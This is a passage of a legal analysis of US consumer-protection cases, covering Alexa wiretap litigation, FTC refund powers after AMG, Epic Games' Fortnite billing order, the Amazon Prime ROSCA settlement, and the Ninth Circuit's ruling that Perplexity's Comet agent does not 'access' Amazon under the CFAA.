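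The FTC does not face this obstacle, since it only has to show that a practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers. The deletion failures that did not help the plaintiffs in 2026 had already supported two of the FTC's four counts against Amazon. Lasnik also expected consumers to read more than the FTC's cases might suggest. He held the plaintiffs to Amazon's FAQs, which he considered easy to find and clearly written, although nobody has to open them to use Alexa. By contrast, a majority of FTC commissioners thought in 2014 that a notice in Apple's terms and conditions was not enough.

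The plaintiffs asked Lasnik in April 2026 to restore the class claim, arguing that he had ignored competing evidence about what Amazon disclosed. Amazon opposed the request on 15 May, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*, a timeline of the case.

### Garner v. Amazon: everyone else in the house

The unregistered users had tapped nothing, so their wiretap claims were stronger. Amazon offered several reasons why they had nevertheless agreed to be recorded.

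One of Amazon's arguments relied on agency law, which it had also used to argue that children could spend their parents' money. Amazon said that two of the plaintiffs, Michael McNealy and Lorlie Tesoriero, had let their spouses register the device on their behalf. The argument succeeded against McNealy. He and his wife had bought their first Alexa device together, he had let her do anything she wanted in his name with electronic equipment, and she had programmed functions he asked for, so her consent counted as his. Tesoriero had said only that she left technical things to her husband. He had bought and set up the device, and Lasnik found no sign that she had been involved in the purchase. A jury might still read her remark as permission, but it was not clear enough for Amazon to win without a trial.

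Amazon also wrote its terms to bind everyone who uses Alexa under a customer's account. Lasnik rejected this because using an appliance that someone else bought does not make a person a party to the contract of sale, and because the plaintiffs relied on the wiretap statutes, not on Amazon's terms. Users don't have to sign in to Alexa, so they never claim to be the account holder, unlike a husband in an earlier case who had shopped through his wife's Amazon account.

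Amazon's best argument was that anyone who lives with Alexa knows that it records. In *State v. Townsend* (2002), Washington's Supreme Court held that a man who sent emails and chat messages had implicitly consented to their being recorded, because he knew the technology worked that way. Judge Lasnik accepted the comparison for deliberate commands, since Alexa has to record a question about the weather to answer it, but not for false wakes, when Alexa starts recording by mistake. In those cases people are talking to each other and not using the technology, so they have not accepted its risks.

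Tesoriero knew that Alexa responded to its wake word and had created a voice profile, but this did not prove that, before she sued in 2021, she knew it might record her other conversations. She did know from then on, because she had alleged it in her lawsuit. Judge Lasnik held that she implicitly consented to every later recording by continuing to live with the device.

That part of the ruling is hard on people who share a home. Tesoriero's husband had set up the device, and to keep her rights she would have had to stay out of range or persuade him to unplug it. It also weakens the law's protection as accidental recording becomes better known. After years of news reports and two widely advertised settlements, a company can more easily argue that any adult in the room knew the risk.

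The Washington statute applies only to devices "designed to record" conversations, and Amazon argued that Alexa was not designed to record those meant for other people. Lasnik answered that Alexa was designed to record speech, and that recording the wrong speech by accident made no difference. Amazon also argued that false wakes catch only scraps of sound, not a "private conversation". Lasnik thought this might be true of some recordings, so someone would have to check each one.

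Federal law prohibits only intentional interception. It does not apply when Alexa records a command, because Amazon is then a party to the communication. In a false wake, Amazon is not a party. Lasnik left for trial whether such a recording is intentional if Amazon did not want that particular one but sold the device knowing that about one recording in a hundred would be a mistake. This is the most important open question in the case, because every maker of a device with a wake word knows that some recordings will be accidental.

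The wiretap claims of Tesoriero, Ricky Babani in Florida and Caron Watkins in Maryland survived. The Florida and Maryland state claims did so mainly because Amazon had not analysed those states' laws separately, so their survival shows little about how the laws apply to Alexa. The surviving claims cover only false wakes and had not gone to trial by the time of Amazon's May 2026 filing.

Lasnik refused in 2025 to let the unregistered users sue as a class. He would have had to ask what each of them knew about Alexa and whether each expected privacy near it, Top Class Actions reported. The users also had no method for counting each person's unauthorised recordings, according to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025). Without that count, nobody could calculate what Amazon owed them.

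The people who could sue together had all accepted the same terms, which helped to defeat their claims. Anyone who had not accepted any terms still had a claim but had to bring it individually. The federal Wiretap Act allows fixed damages of $10,000, or $100 for each day of violation if that is more. Three claims at $10,000 total $30,000, which would barely cover a few days of Amazon's legal fees. A ruling that Amazon intended its false wakes would cost it far more, because other households could then use the same argument.

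The counting problem may be worse for newer assistants. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed a proposed class action accusing Google of using its Gemini assistant to track private emails, chats and video calls. The plaintiffs had not been specific enough about what data Google accessed, though the judge allowed them to try again. Alexa customers can play back accidental recordings in their voice history, but people whose assistant has read their email may have no similar record to show a court.

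### What changed in the products

According to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*, the settlement required Apple to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019. Apple also had to publish a page explaining how customers can opt in to "Improve Siri", its programme for using recordings, and what it stores if they do. Apple introduced the opt-in in October 2019, so the deletion requirement covered recordings made under the earlier system. The settlement did not limit accidental activations. Levine and Insurance Journal report only monetary terms for Google's settlement.

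Press reports and a proceeding by Hamburg's regulator led the companies to make their largest changes to human review within weeks, in August and September 2019, years before either company paid anyone. The lawsuits may have encouraged the companies to keep those changes.

Amazon, by contrast, ended local processing of commands in March 2025. That option, called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", had existed only on a few Echo models in the United States, and Amazon switched the customers who used it to "Don't save recordings". Under that setting, Amazon deletes the audio after processing a request, but its servers first receive all of it, including accidental recordings that would previously have stayed in the house.

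Lasnik's reasoning gives customers little help against this change. The plaintiffs had tried to distinguish speakers that handle commands locally from those that stream them to Amazon. He found the distinction irrelevant for deliberate commands, because the issue was whether a person had consented to the recording, not where Amazon made, stored or processed it.

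## Charges without consent after 2021: Epic Games and Amazon Prime

While the lawsuits over voice recordings were going on, the FTC lost the power it had used to win refunds from Amazon for children's purchases. It has since had to recover money on other legal grounds, as it did in a case about unwanted purchases in the video game Fortnite and another about Prime, Amazon's subscription for faster delivery and other benefits.

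### The end of refunds under Section 13(b)

Scott Tucker and his companies made payday loans, small short-term loans at high interest. The FTC sued in federal court, alleging deceptive practices, and the judge ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion. The order rested on Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency ask a court for a permanent injunction without first holding its own proceeding. The FTC had used the same section against Amazon in 2014. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order against Tucker, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed it in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021).

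Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion began with the wording of Section 13(b), which allows injunctions but does not mention money for past harm. An injunction governs what a company does in future. Two years after enacting Section 13(b), Congress added Section 19, which does allow refunds but with conditions and limits. Breyer thought Congress was unlikely to have written those conditions if the FTC could avoid them by using Section 13(b). The FTC objected that its other powers were not enough to repay consumers, and the Court told it to take that argument to Congress.

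The loss was serious, because Section 13(b) had been the agency's main way of obtaining money for first-time violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Three routes remain:

1. The FTC can bring a case before its own administrative judge, obtain a final order against the practice, and then sue for refunds under Section 19. In that second case, it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.
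2. It can go straight to court if a company has broken an FTC rule, or a statute that Congress treats like one. Section 19 then allows refunds, normally with a three-year time limit. The FTC can also seek civil penalties if the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the law.
3. It can settle, since a company may agree to pay without a court ordering it to.

The first route is slow because the FTC has to win twice before anyone gets a refund. The second is faster but requires a suitable rule. COPPA provided one in the case over children's Alexa recordings.

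### Accidental purchases in Fortnite

Fortnite has more than 400 million users, many of them children. The basic game is free, but its developer, Epic Games, sells a currency called V-Bucks, which players spend on costumes, dance moves and other extras. Somebody first buys V-Bucks with a card, and a player then exchanges them for an item. The FTC objected to Epic's conduct at both steps.

Epic saved parents' card details by default. Children could then buy more V-Bucks by pressing buttons, without a PIN, a password or the card's security code, according to the FTC's *Epic Games, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2023). One parent authorised a single purchase for an 11-year-old and found $140 in further charges just over a week later. Epic's fraud consultant recommended asking for the security code. Epic eventually did, but the FTC alleged that by then it had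 billed account holders for millions of V-Bucks transactions, many of them unauthorised.

These charges closely resembled the ones in the app store cases. The second step raised a newer problem, because players of all ages, including adults spending their own V-Bucks, bought things by mistake. On a PlayStation controller, the cross button previewed some items and the square button bought them, but for other items the two were reversed. On phones, Epic put the preview button very close to the purchase button. Players also reported buying things while waking the game from sleep mode or waiting for it to load. A single press completed the purchase without a confirmation screen.

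An Epic employee called the missing confirmation screen "a bit of a dark UX pattern", meaning a user experience design that steers people into choices they did not mean to make. Epic rejected a confirmation screen partly because it might reduce "impulse purchases". That makes it hard to argue that Epic was only trying to save players time, though a company may have good reasons to prefer a quick checkout, as Amazon argued in 2016. Epic had received more than a million complaints about unwanted charges.

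The app store cases depended on who had pressed the button. In Epic's case, the right person often pressed it but did not mean to buy anything, so the FTC treated a press as consent only if the design made it a reasonably reliable sign of what the player wanted. The FTC also treated the loss of V-Bucks as a charge, although the player had already paid Epic for them. That seems right, since V-Bucks cost real money and a player who loses them by accident has to buy more.

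Epic refused refunds for some purchases and hid the request form for others in the game's settings, though it could have reduced the harm by reversing mistakes quickly. The employee who designed the form reported that no player had found it in the latest round of testing and asked whether to make it easier to find. A superior answered, "it is perfect where it is at."

### Locked accounts and the $245 million order

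Customers who cannot get a refund from a seller can ask their card company to reverse the charge (a chargeback). When Fortnite customers did this, Epic locked their accounts, and they lost access to everything they had bought in the game, which the FTC said could be worth thousands of dollars. Even when Epic agreed to unlock an account, it warned the customer that another dispute could lead to a lifetime ban.

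Epic locked the whole account when a customer disputed a charge. A parent trying to recover a single charge therefore risked a child's entire collection, so some parents probably paid for purchases they had good grounds to dispute. Sellers need some protection against customers who dispute a payment and keep what they bought, but Epic could have removed only the disputed item.

The FTC announced the settlement in December 2022 and made the order final on 14 March 2023, according to Orrick's *FTC finalizes gaming company order on dark patterns* (2023). Epic had to pay $245 million for refunds. The order lasts 20 years and prohibits Epic from charging people without express, informed consent, using dark patterns to obtain that consent, or denying people access to their accounts because they disputed a charge. According to Venable's *Ready, Aim, Fire* (2022), the proposed order also required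 Epic to make it as easy to cancel a charge as to incur one.

Epic paid $520 million in total. Of that, $275 million was a civil penalty in a separate federal case for violating the COPPA Rule, and it went to the US Treasury. The other $245 million came from an administrative order that Epic accepted in the billing case. If Epic had contested that case, the FTC would have had to win twice before it could force Epic to pay refunds.

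Players had to apply for refunds. The FTC sent 629,344 payments worth more than $72 million in December 2024, or about $115 each. In June 2025 it sent another 969,173 payments worth more than $126 million, or about $130 each, according to the FTC's refund page. This left roughly $47 million of the settlement for later claims, and the agency expected to make more payments in 2026.

### What ROSCA requires

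Prime is a subscription, so the FTC had a statute to use against Amazon that it had lacked in the app store cases. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) covers online sales with a "negative option feature", meaning that the seller treats a customer's silence, or failure to cancel, as acceptance of an offer. Anyone who charges customers in this way must do three things:

1. clearly and conspicuously disclose all material terms in text before obtaining the customer's billing information;
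2. obtain the customer's express informed consent before charging a card or account;
3. provide simple ways to stop recurring charges.

Congress made a breach of ROSCA count as a breach of an FTC rule, which lets the agency seek refunds under Section 19 as well as penalties. HackerNoon's *Amazon Accused of Violating the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act*, a repost of part of the FTC's complaint, gives the maximum penalty as $50,120 per violation. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) cited ROSCA and Section 19 alongside Section 13(b), which could support only an injunction after the *AMG* decision.

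### Joining and leaving Prime

*Order* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2025) describes how Amazon offered Prime to people who were buying something else. Until October 2022, a typical customer chose a delivery option and a payment card, and then came to a page about Prime. One version of this page had a large orange button offering "FREE Same-Day Delivery". Customers who clicked it joined Prime, even if they never completed their purchase. To continue without joining, they had to click a link that began "No thanks" and stated that they did not want free delivery. Amazon charged new members' cards either immediately or after a free trial.

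On the final checkout page, Amazon offered Prime again, called it "FREE" four times and promised "no commitments". It also told some shoppers that Prime would save them money on an order that already qualified for free delivery.

An internal Amazon document called unintentional sign-ups "an unspoken cancer", and another acknowledged that customers signed up without knowing it. But several employees testified that only a small number of people joined by mistake, and the company had a team working on shoppers' frustrations. Amazon also offered expert testimony that the design made people more likely to notice the terms.

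Amazon internally called the online cancellation process "Iliad". Members had to confirm on three successive pages that they wanted to leave. The button on the first page was labelled "Cancel My Benefits" but only led to the next page, which offered cheaper or different plans. Amazon changed the label to "Continue to Cancel" in 2021 after the European Commission raised concerns, but American customers did not get the new label until October 2022. Amazon cut the process to two pages in the United States in March 2023.

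A three-page cancellation process is not necessarily difficult, and Amazon had research suggesting that customers could find and finish it. The FTC's better evidence was that many people who started to cancel but did not finish used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days, which suggests they had not changed their minds about leaving.

### The card before the terms

On 17 September 2025, five days before the trial, Judge John Chun decided part of the case. Amazon first argued that ROSCA did not cover Prime because a customer accepts the offer once, by clicking a button, and each later payment merely carries out that agreement. Chun rejected this argument because members could cancel at any time and Amazon charged them separately for each period. Each renewal was therefore like a new contract, which the customer accepted by doing nothing.

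The FTC also won on the timing of Amazon's disclosures. Amazon collected a customer's card details on the payment page and disclosed the terms of Prime on the next page. Amazon argued that it obtained consent to *use* the card for Prime when it disclosed the terms. But the statute requires disclosure before a company *obtains* the billing information, and Chun thought no reasonable jury could find for Amazon on this point.

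The ruling doesn't prevent shops from keeping cards on file. In an earlier decision in the case, Chun explained that a company may offer to fill in a stored card if it gives customers that choice after the disclosures. Amazon could have complied by stating Prime's price and renewal terms and then asking which card to use.

Under this part of the decision, Amazon had taken card details too early even from a customer who read every word and wanted Prime, so it did not matter whether Amazon had misled anyone. This strict reading may seem excessive where the customer suffered no harm, but it lets a regulator check compliance by looking at the order of the pages, without surveying customers about what they understood. Amazon waived its right to appeal when it settled, so no higher court will review the reading in this case.

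Chun left the more contested questions to the jury: whether the terms were clear and conspicuous, whether customers gave informed consent, and whether cancelling was simple. He adopted Amazon's definition of "simple" as readily understood or performed. Amazon said it met this standard because members could also cancel by phone, email or online chat. Chun answered that a jury could find these methods were not simple if a reasonable customer would not have known about them.

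He also decided that two executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, would be personally liable for any violations the FTC proved Amazon had committed while they controlled Prime. The jury would have had to decide whether a third executive, Russell Grandinetti, was liable.

Penalties and refunds were also still in dispute. To win penalties, the FTC had to show that Amazon knew or should have known it was breaking the law. Amazon's employees said they had thought the design was lawful, but the FTC had told the company in 2021 that it was investigating possible ROSCA violations. Refunds normally could not go back further than 21 June 2020, three years before the lawsuit. The FTC argued for an exception on the grounds that Amazon had obstructed its investigation, and Chun refused to rule out an exception before trial.

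### The $2.5 billion settlement

The jury never answered these questions, because the parties settled on the fourth day of the trial, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and provide $1.5 billion for refunds. This was the third ROSCA case in which the FTC had obtained a civil penalty. Lindsay and Ghani did not have to pay but must follow parts of the order for three years.

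The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order* (2025) divides the refunds into stages:

- People who joined through one of the disputed designs between 23 June 2019 and 23 June 2025, and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period, get their fees back automatically, up to $51.
- People who used up to ten benefits can claim up to $51 if they joined unintentionally or tried and failed to cancel.
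- If these payments total less than $1 billion, Amazon must make further automatic payments, starting with those who used no more than four benefits, until the total reaches that amount.

Anything left in the fund after that returns to Amazon, so the settlement could cost the company as little as $2 billion in penalties and refunds. The arrangement is still better for customers than the 2016 order on children's purchases, because automatic payments can reach people who never noticed they had joined Prime.

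Counting benefits is a sensible but imprecise way to find these people. A frequent shopper who joined by accident could unknowingly use Prime delivery more than ten times a year and get no refund. The order reduces this problem a little by not counting fast delivery that would have been free anyway.

The FTC's claim that the fund would provide "full relief" for an estimated 35 million people is doubtful. Prime cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year at the time (Fortune, 2025), so a monthly member would pass the $51 limit in the fourth month. If all 35 million were owed $51, the total would be $1.785 billion, more than the fund holds.

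The conduct terms last ten years and apply to Prime in the United States and any programme that replaces it. Amazon must offer a clear button to decline, without wording such as "no thanks, I don't want free shipping". The button to join must mention Prime, and the sign-up page must give the price and state that the membership renews. Amazon must disclose the terms before it collects billing information. Members must be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join, and the process must not be difficult, costly, confusing or time consuming.

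The FTC had tried to impose similar duties on all subscription sellers with its "click-to-cancel" rule, which an appeals court struck down in July 2025. The settlement achieves many of the rule's goals, as Proskauer noted, but only for one company's subscription.

### How the basis for refunds changed

The 2016 judgment on children's purchases and the two later cases all concerned charges without proper consent, but the FTC obtained money in different ways.

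| | Amazon in-app purchases, 2016 | Epic's billing case, 2023 | Amazon Prime, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 5 | Section 5 | Section 5 and ROSCA |
| Outcome | Court ruling on liability | Administrative consent order | Partial court ruling, then settlement |
| Basis for refunds | Section 13(b) | Epic's agreement | Section 19 through ROSCA, by settlement |
| Refunds | On request, with no minimum | $245 million | $1 billion to $1.5 billion |
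| Civil penalty | None | None | $1 billion |

If Judge Coughenour had decided the children's purchase case after *AMG*, the FTC could have proved that Amazon broke the law and still won no remedy. Coughenour refused an injunction because Amazon had already changed its system, and Section 13(b) would no longer have supported refunds. ROSCA would not have helped either, because a child's $20 purchase in a game is a one-time charge, not one that renews unless somebody cancels it.

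The FTC could have started again with an administrative case, but Section 19 would then have required it to prove that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. Coughenour had not needed to find this. The FTC would therefore find it harder to recover money for a one-off charge than for a subscription, including when an AI agent makes the purchase.

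## The first court ruling and official positions on AI agents

Amazon was the defendant in many of the cases over purchases and recordings, but in November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser can shop on Amazon for its users. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity, holding that the browser's user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers. The ruling was the first by a federal appeals court to apply the main US anti-hacking law to an AI agent, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

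The judges had to decide who is acting when an AI agent shops. Consumer cases over agents will raise a similar question, although this case was not about consumer protection and no consumer was a party to it. Seven weeks after the ruling, the chairman of the FTC said that companies are responsible for their agents, which sounds like the opposite of what the court held.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

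Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and loads web pages like any other browser. It also has an optional agent called the Assistant. If a user asks the Assistant to find dog food on Amazon, this is what happens:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it, with the user's request, to Perplexity's servers.
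3. Perplexity's servers work out what to do next and send an instruction back to the user's computer.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction on the page, for example by opening a product listing, and the browser loads whatever comes next.

Amazon's servers therefore communicate only with the user's browser, although Perplexity's servers choose the steps. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the judges found the clearest account of this arrangement in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The EFF, a digital rights group, filed the brief in support of Perplexity with Mozilla and three other organisations. The judges considered the brief's description consistent with what both companies had told them.

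### Amazon's objections and the injunction

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, on 31 October, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had once agreed to keep agents out of the store until the two companies settled on terms, but had then changed course. Amazon noticed the Assistant in its store in August 2025 and accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome.

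Amazon wanted agents to identify themselves. A browser normally sends each website a short line of text, the user-agent string, that names the software making the request. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have revealed the Assistant, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The string would also have let Amazon block the Assistant, so the dispute over transparency was largely about whether Amazon could keep agents out. Amazon also tried technical blocks, but they did not work.

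Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law, and a similar California statute. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law against hacking, but it also lets victims sue. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction that barred the Assistant from customers' Amazon accounts. She thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, and she did not think customers' permission was enough. But she called the question close.

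Comet's users never lost access because the Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold just before it was due to take effect on 17 March (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

### Why the panel held that the user "accesses" Amazon

Three judges heard the appeal in Seattle on 11 June. One of them, Eric Tung, suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. Another, John Hinderaker, said that nobody wrote the 1986 statute with AI in mind and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

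To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, and so obtained information from it. It also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which it had done in the district court. The deciding issue on appeal was the meaning of "accessed". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had interpreted access to mean entering a computer system or a part of one.

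Perplexity argued that it had never accessed Amazon's computers, because none of its own had contacted them. It also argued that any intent to open a protected page, such as the checkout, belonged to the user who had asked for the purchase. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card details at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant's actions, and that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

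Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion for the panel, which found that Perplexity did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The panel also found that Perplexity did not use the Assistant as a tool to enter them, because receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves amount to entry; the user entered the servers, with the Assistant's help.

The Assistant could not be the one that gained access either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access in a prohibited way, and the panel read that word as referring to people and organisations. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the panel's explanation that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

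The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. The rule applies in civil cases too when the same words define a crime. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, the customers who asked it to shop might have helped commit a crime. The judges did not believe Congress intended this when it wrote a law against hackers.

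Amazon's claim under the California statute failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, to include causing a computer to process data, but the panel held that it still applies only to the person who gains access or causes it.

### Whether the routing or the user's request matters more

Law firms that advise AI companies have focused on how data is routed. Wilson Sonsini advises companies not to connect their own computers directly to the websites their agents use. Under that advice, a browser on the customer's laptop is safer for the company than one in its own data centre.

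The routing alone cannot be the explanation, though. Suppose a criminal secretly installs a program on someone's laptop and uses it to open the owner's bank account. The criminal's computer may never contact the bank, but few people would say that the laptop's owner broke in. Comet is different because its user asked for the shopping. The panel took this into account, noting that the Assistant depends on the user's direction as well as Perplexity's instructions.

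The ruling relies on the user's direction, which is a weaker basis when the request is vague. Someone who tells the Assistant to buy a particular bag of dog food from Amazon has chosen the shop and the product, but someone who asks it to keep the dog fed for under $50 a month leaves both choices to the Assistant and may not know it will visit Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that the panel left room for a different result if an agent had more autonomy or more direct contact with a website's servers.

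Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for continuing to have promotional messages sent through Facebook. The panel distinguished that case because Power Ventures' own systems had caused the messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's computer. The *Power Ventures* judges had also focused on whether the company had permission, and had assumed that it gained access.

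In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a district court had declined to hold a company liable for a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to users' computers. The Assistant does much more than that extension, because it chooses products and opens pages. But the panel gave more weight to the fact that neither company's servers contacted the website directly.

Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, raised an older case that is harder to reconcile with the ruling. In 2007 Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers quickly buy seats for popular concerts. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers operated the software, but RMG kept helping them, for example by relaying their requests through many internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. If the user is always the actor, Ticketmaster should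 perhaps have sued only the brokers. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a company helps and to treat it as the actor once that help crosses some "currently invisible line".

### What the ruling left undecided

The Ninth Circuit was reviewing a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. District courts in the western states must follow its reading of the word "whoever". The description of how Comet works is an early finding about one product, and later evidence could change it.

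The panel also limited its decision to access under the two computer crime statutes. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Judge Smith wrote. The panel expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, such as a tort claim (a civil claim for harm). That reservation matters more to consumers than the holding does, because a customer would not sue under the computer crime statutes if the Assistant ordered the wrong product.

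One part of the decision concerned harm to shoppers. To obtain an injunction, Amazon had to show that it would suffer harm that money could not repair later. It argued, among other things, that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a user. The panel found this evidence weak and abstract, and was not convinced by Amazon's security concerns. Judge Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

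The panel found that Amazon had not proved that the Assistant shops badly, which is different from finding that it shops well. Amazon was also poorly placed to make the argument, because it has commercial reasons to want customers to see its own pages. A customer with a receipt for an overpriced product, or a regulator with thousands of such receipts, would have much better evidence.

### Amazon turns to its terms of use

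On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reported. It argued that the panel should have deferred to Judge Chesney's findings and followed *Power Ventures*. In a passage published by MLex (2026), it also warned that website owners would lose control over "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" entering their secure systems. The court refused on 10 September and left the ruling in place.

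Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon directly, it will undermine the main fact the panel relied on, and its computer access claim could become viable again.

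Amazon has also begun to enforce its contract with customers. The panel had noted in a footnote that its decision did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. On 20 September, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that access by an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

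Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the agent uses people's passwords and payment methods from secure storage and "has no visibility into" them. Both descriptions could be true, since a company can store a password that its agent never reads.

An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, saying that such apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison makes sense for an app that advertises a restaurant's menu as part of its own service. It is less convincing when customers use software to operate their existing accounts, which is closer to asking a friend to collect a takeaway.

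A website's owner can win a contract claim even after losing a claim over unauthorised computer access. Ropes & Gray cites the dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not count as access without authorisation, but the district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

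However, hiQ itself had broken an agreement, whereas Amazon's message to Muse's users referred to an agreement between Amazon and its customers. The ruling that protects Perplexity could leave its users more exposed, because if the user is the one accessing Amazon, the user may also be the one breaking Amazon's rules. Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against users, and worries that people may need to research whether they have permission each time they visit a website. Amazon would gain little by suing its customers, but it could refuse their orders or threaten to close their accounts.

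### The FTC chairman's statement and the Rytr case

On 25 September 2026, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies are responsible for what their AI agents do. This indicates that a company should not expect the agency to drop a case because software made the choice. The statement is not a rule or a decision, and no court has to follow it.

Ferguson had earlier objected when the FTC tried to hold an AI company responsible for what other people might do with its product. In September 2024 the agency accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of helping its customers deceive shoppers. One of Rytr's features wrote reviews and testimonials. A user could enter a few words and receive a review with details the user had never supplied, and the FTC alleged that some customers had produced very large numbers of these reviews. Rytr agreed to an order that barred it from selling any service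 that generates reviews.

The commissioners approved the case by three votes to two. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, argued in his dissent that people could use the tool honestly, such as to draft a review of something they had bought. He did not think a company broke the law merely because someone might use its product for fraud, and he feared that such cases would discourage useful inventions. The majority reasonably answered that a review full of invented details is of little use to an honest reviewer.

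The FTC made the order final in December 2024 and withdrew it a year later, when Ferguson was chairman. The agency concluded that the complaint had not met the legal requirements of the FTC Act and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration had told the agency to review earlier orders for such burdens. The statute has not changed, but the withdrawal shows that a consent order can be a poor guide to what the FTC will do later.

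Ferguson's two positions are compatible. Rytr's tool could be used to deceive shoppers only if a user decided to publish a false review. When an agent buys the wrong thing or misstates a refund policy, nobody outside the company has chosen the mistake. The positions come closer to conflicting if a user tells an agent to write and post false reviews, because the agent then carries out the whole deception, even though the idea was the user's.

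In October 2026, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection inquiry that followed security incidents involving AI systems. Such a demand is an early step in an investigation, not an accusation that either company broke the law.

Such an inquiry could lead to claims of deceptive security promises or unfairly weak protection, as in the Ring case. The FTC could bring either claim against an AI company without deciding who "accesses" a website, because both concern the company's own promises and precautions. To prove unfairness, it would still have to show that consumers suffered substantial injury, and a security failure inside a laboratory may not have harmed any of them.

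### Businesses that put an agent in front of customers

Perplexity's agent shops on behalf of customers. The law is clearer for businesses that use agents to deal with their own customers. The CMA's guidance of March 2026 treats an agent like an employee, so a shop whose agent refuses a legally required refund cannot use the agent's misunderstanding of the policy as an excuse.

The shop is also responsible for an agent it bought from a supplier, though it may be able to recover its losses from the supplier if their contract allows it. This is sensible because the customer never chose the supplier and probably does not know its name, while the shop can compare suppliers, test the agent before using it and switch it off if it causes problems.

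The comparison with an employee has limits, because a sales assistant who invents a refund policy misleads a few customers before a manager notices, while an agent can give the same wrong answer to thousands in a day. The CMA can act faster than the FTC because, since April 2025, it has been able to decide that a business broke consumer law and fine it without first going to court.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before a tribunal in British Columbia, concerned a chatbot on the airline's website that wrongly told Jake Moffatt he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. According to the tribunal, the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt about C$800. The chatbot only gave information, so the case did not involve an agent, but an airline that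 is responsible for what its software tells a passenger would find it hard to deny responsibility for a booking the software made.

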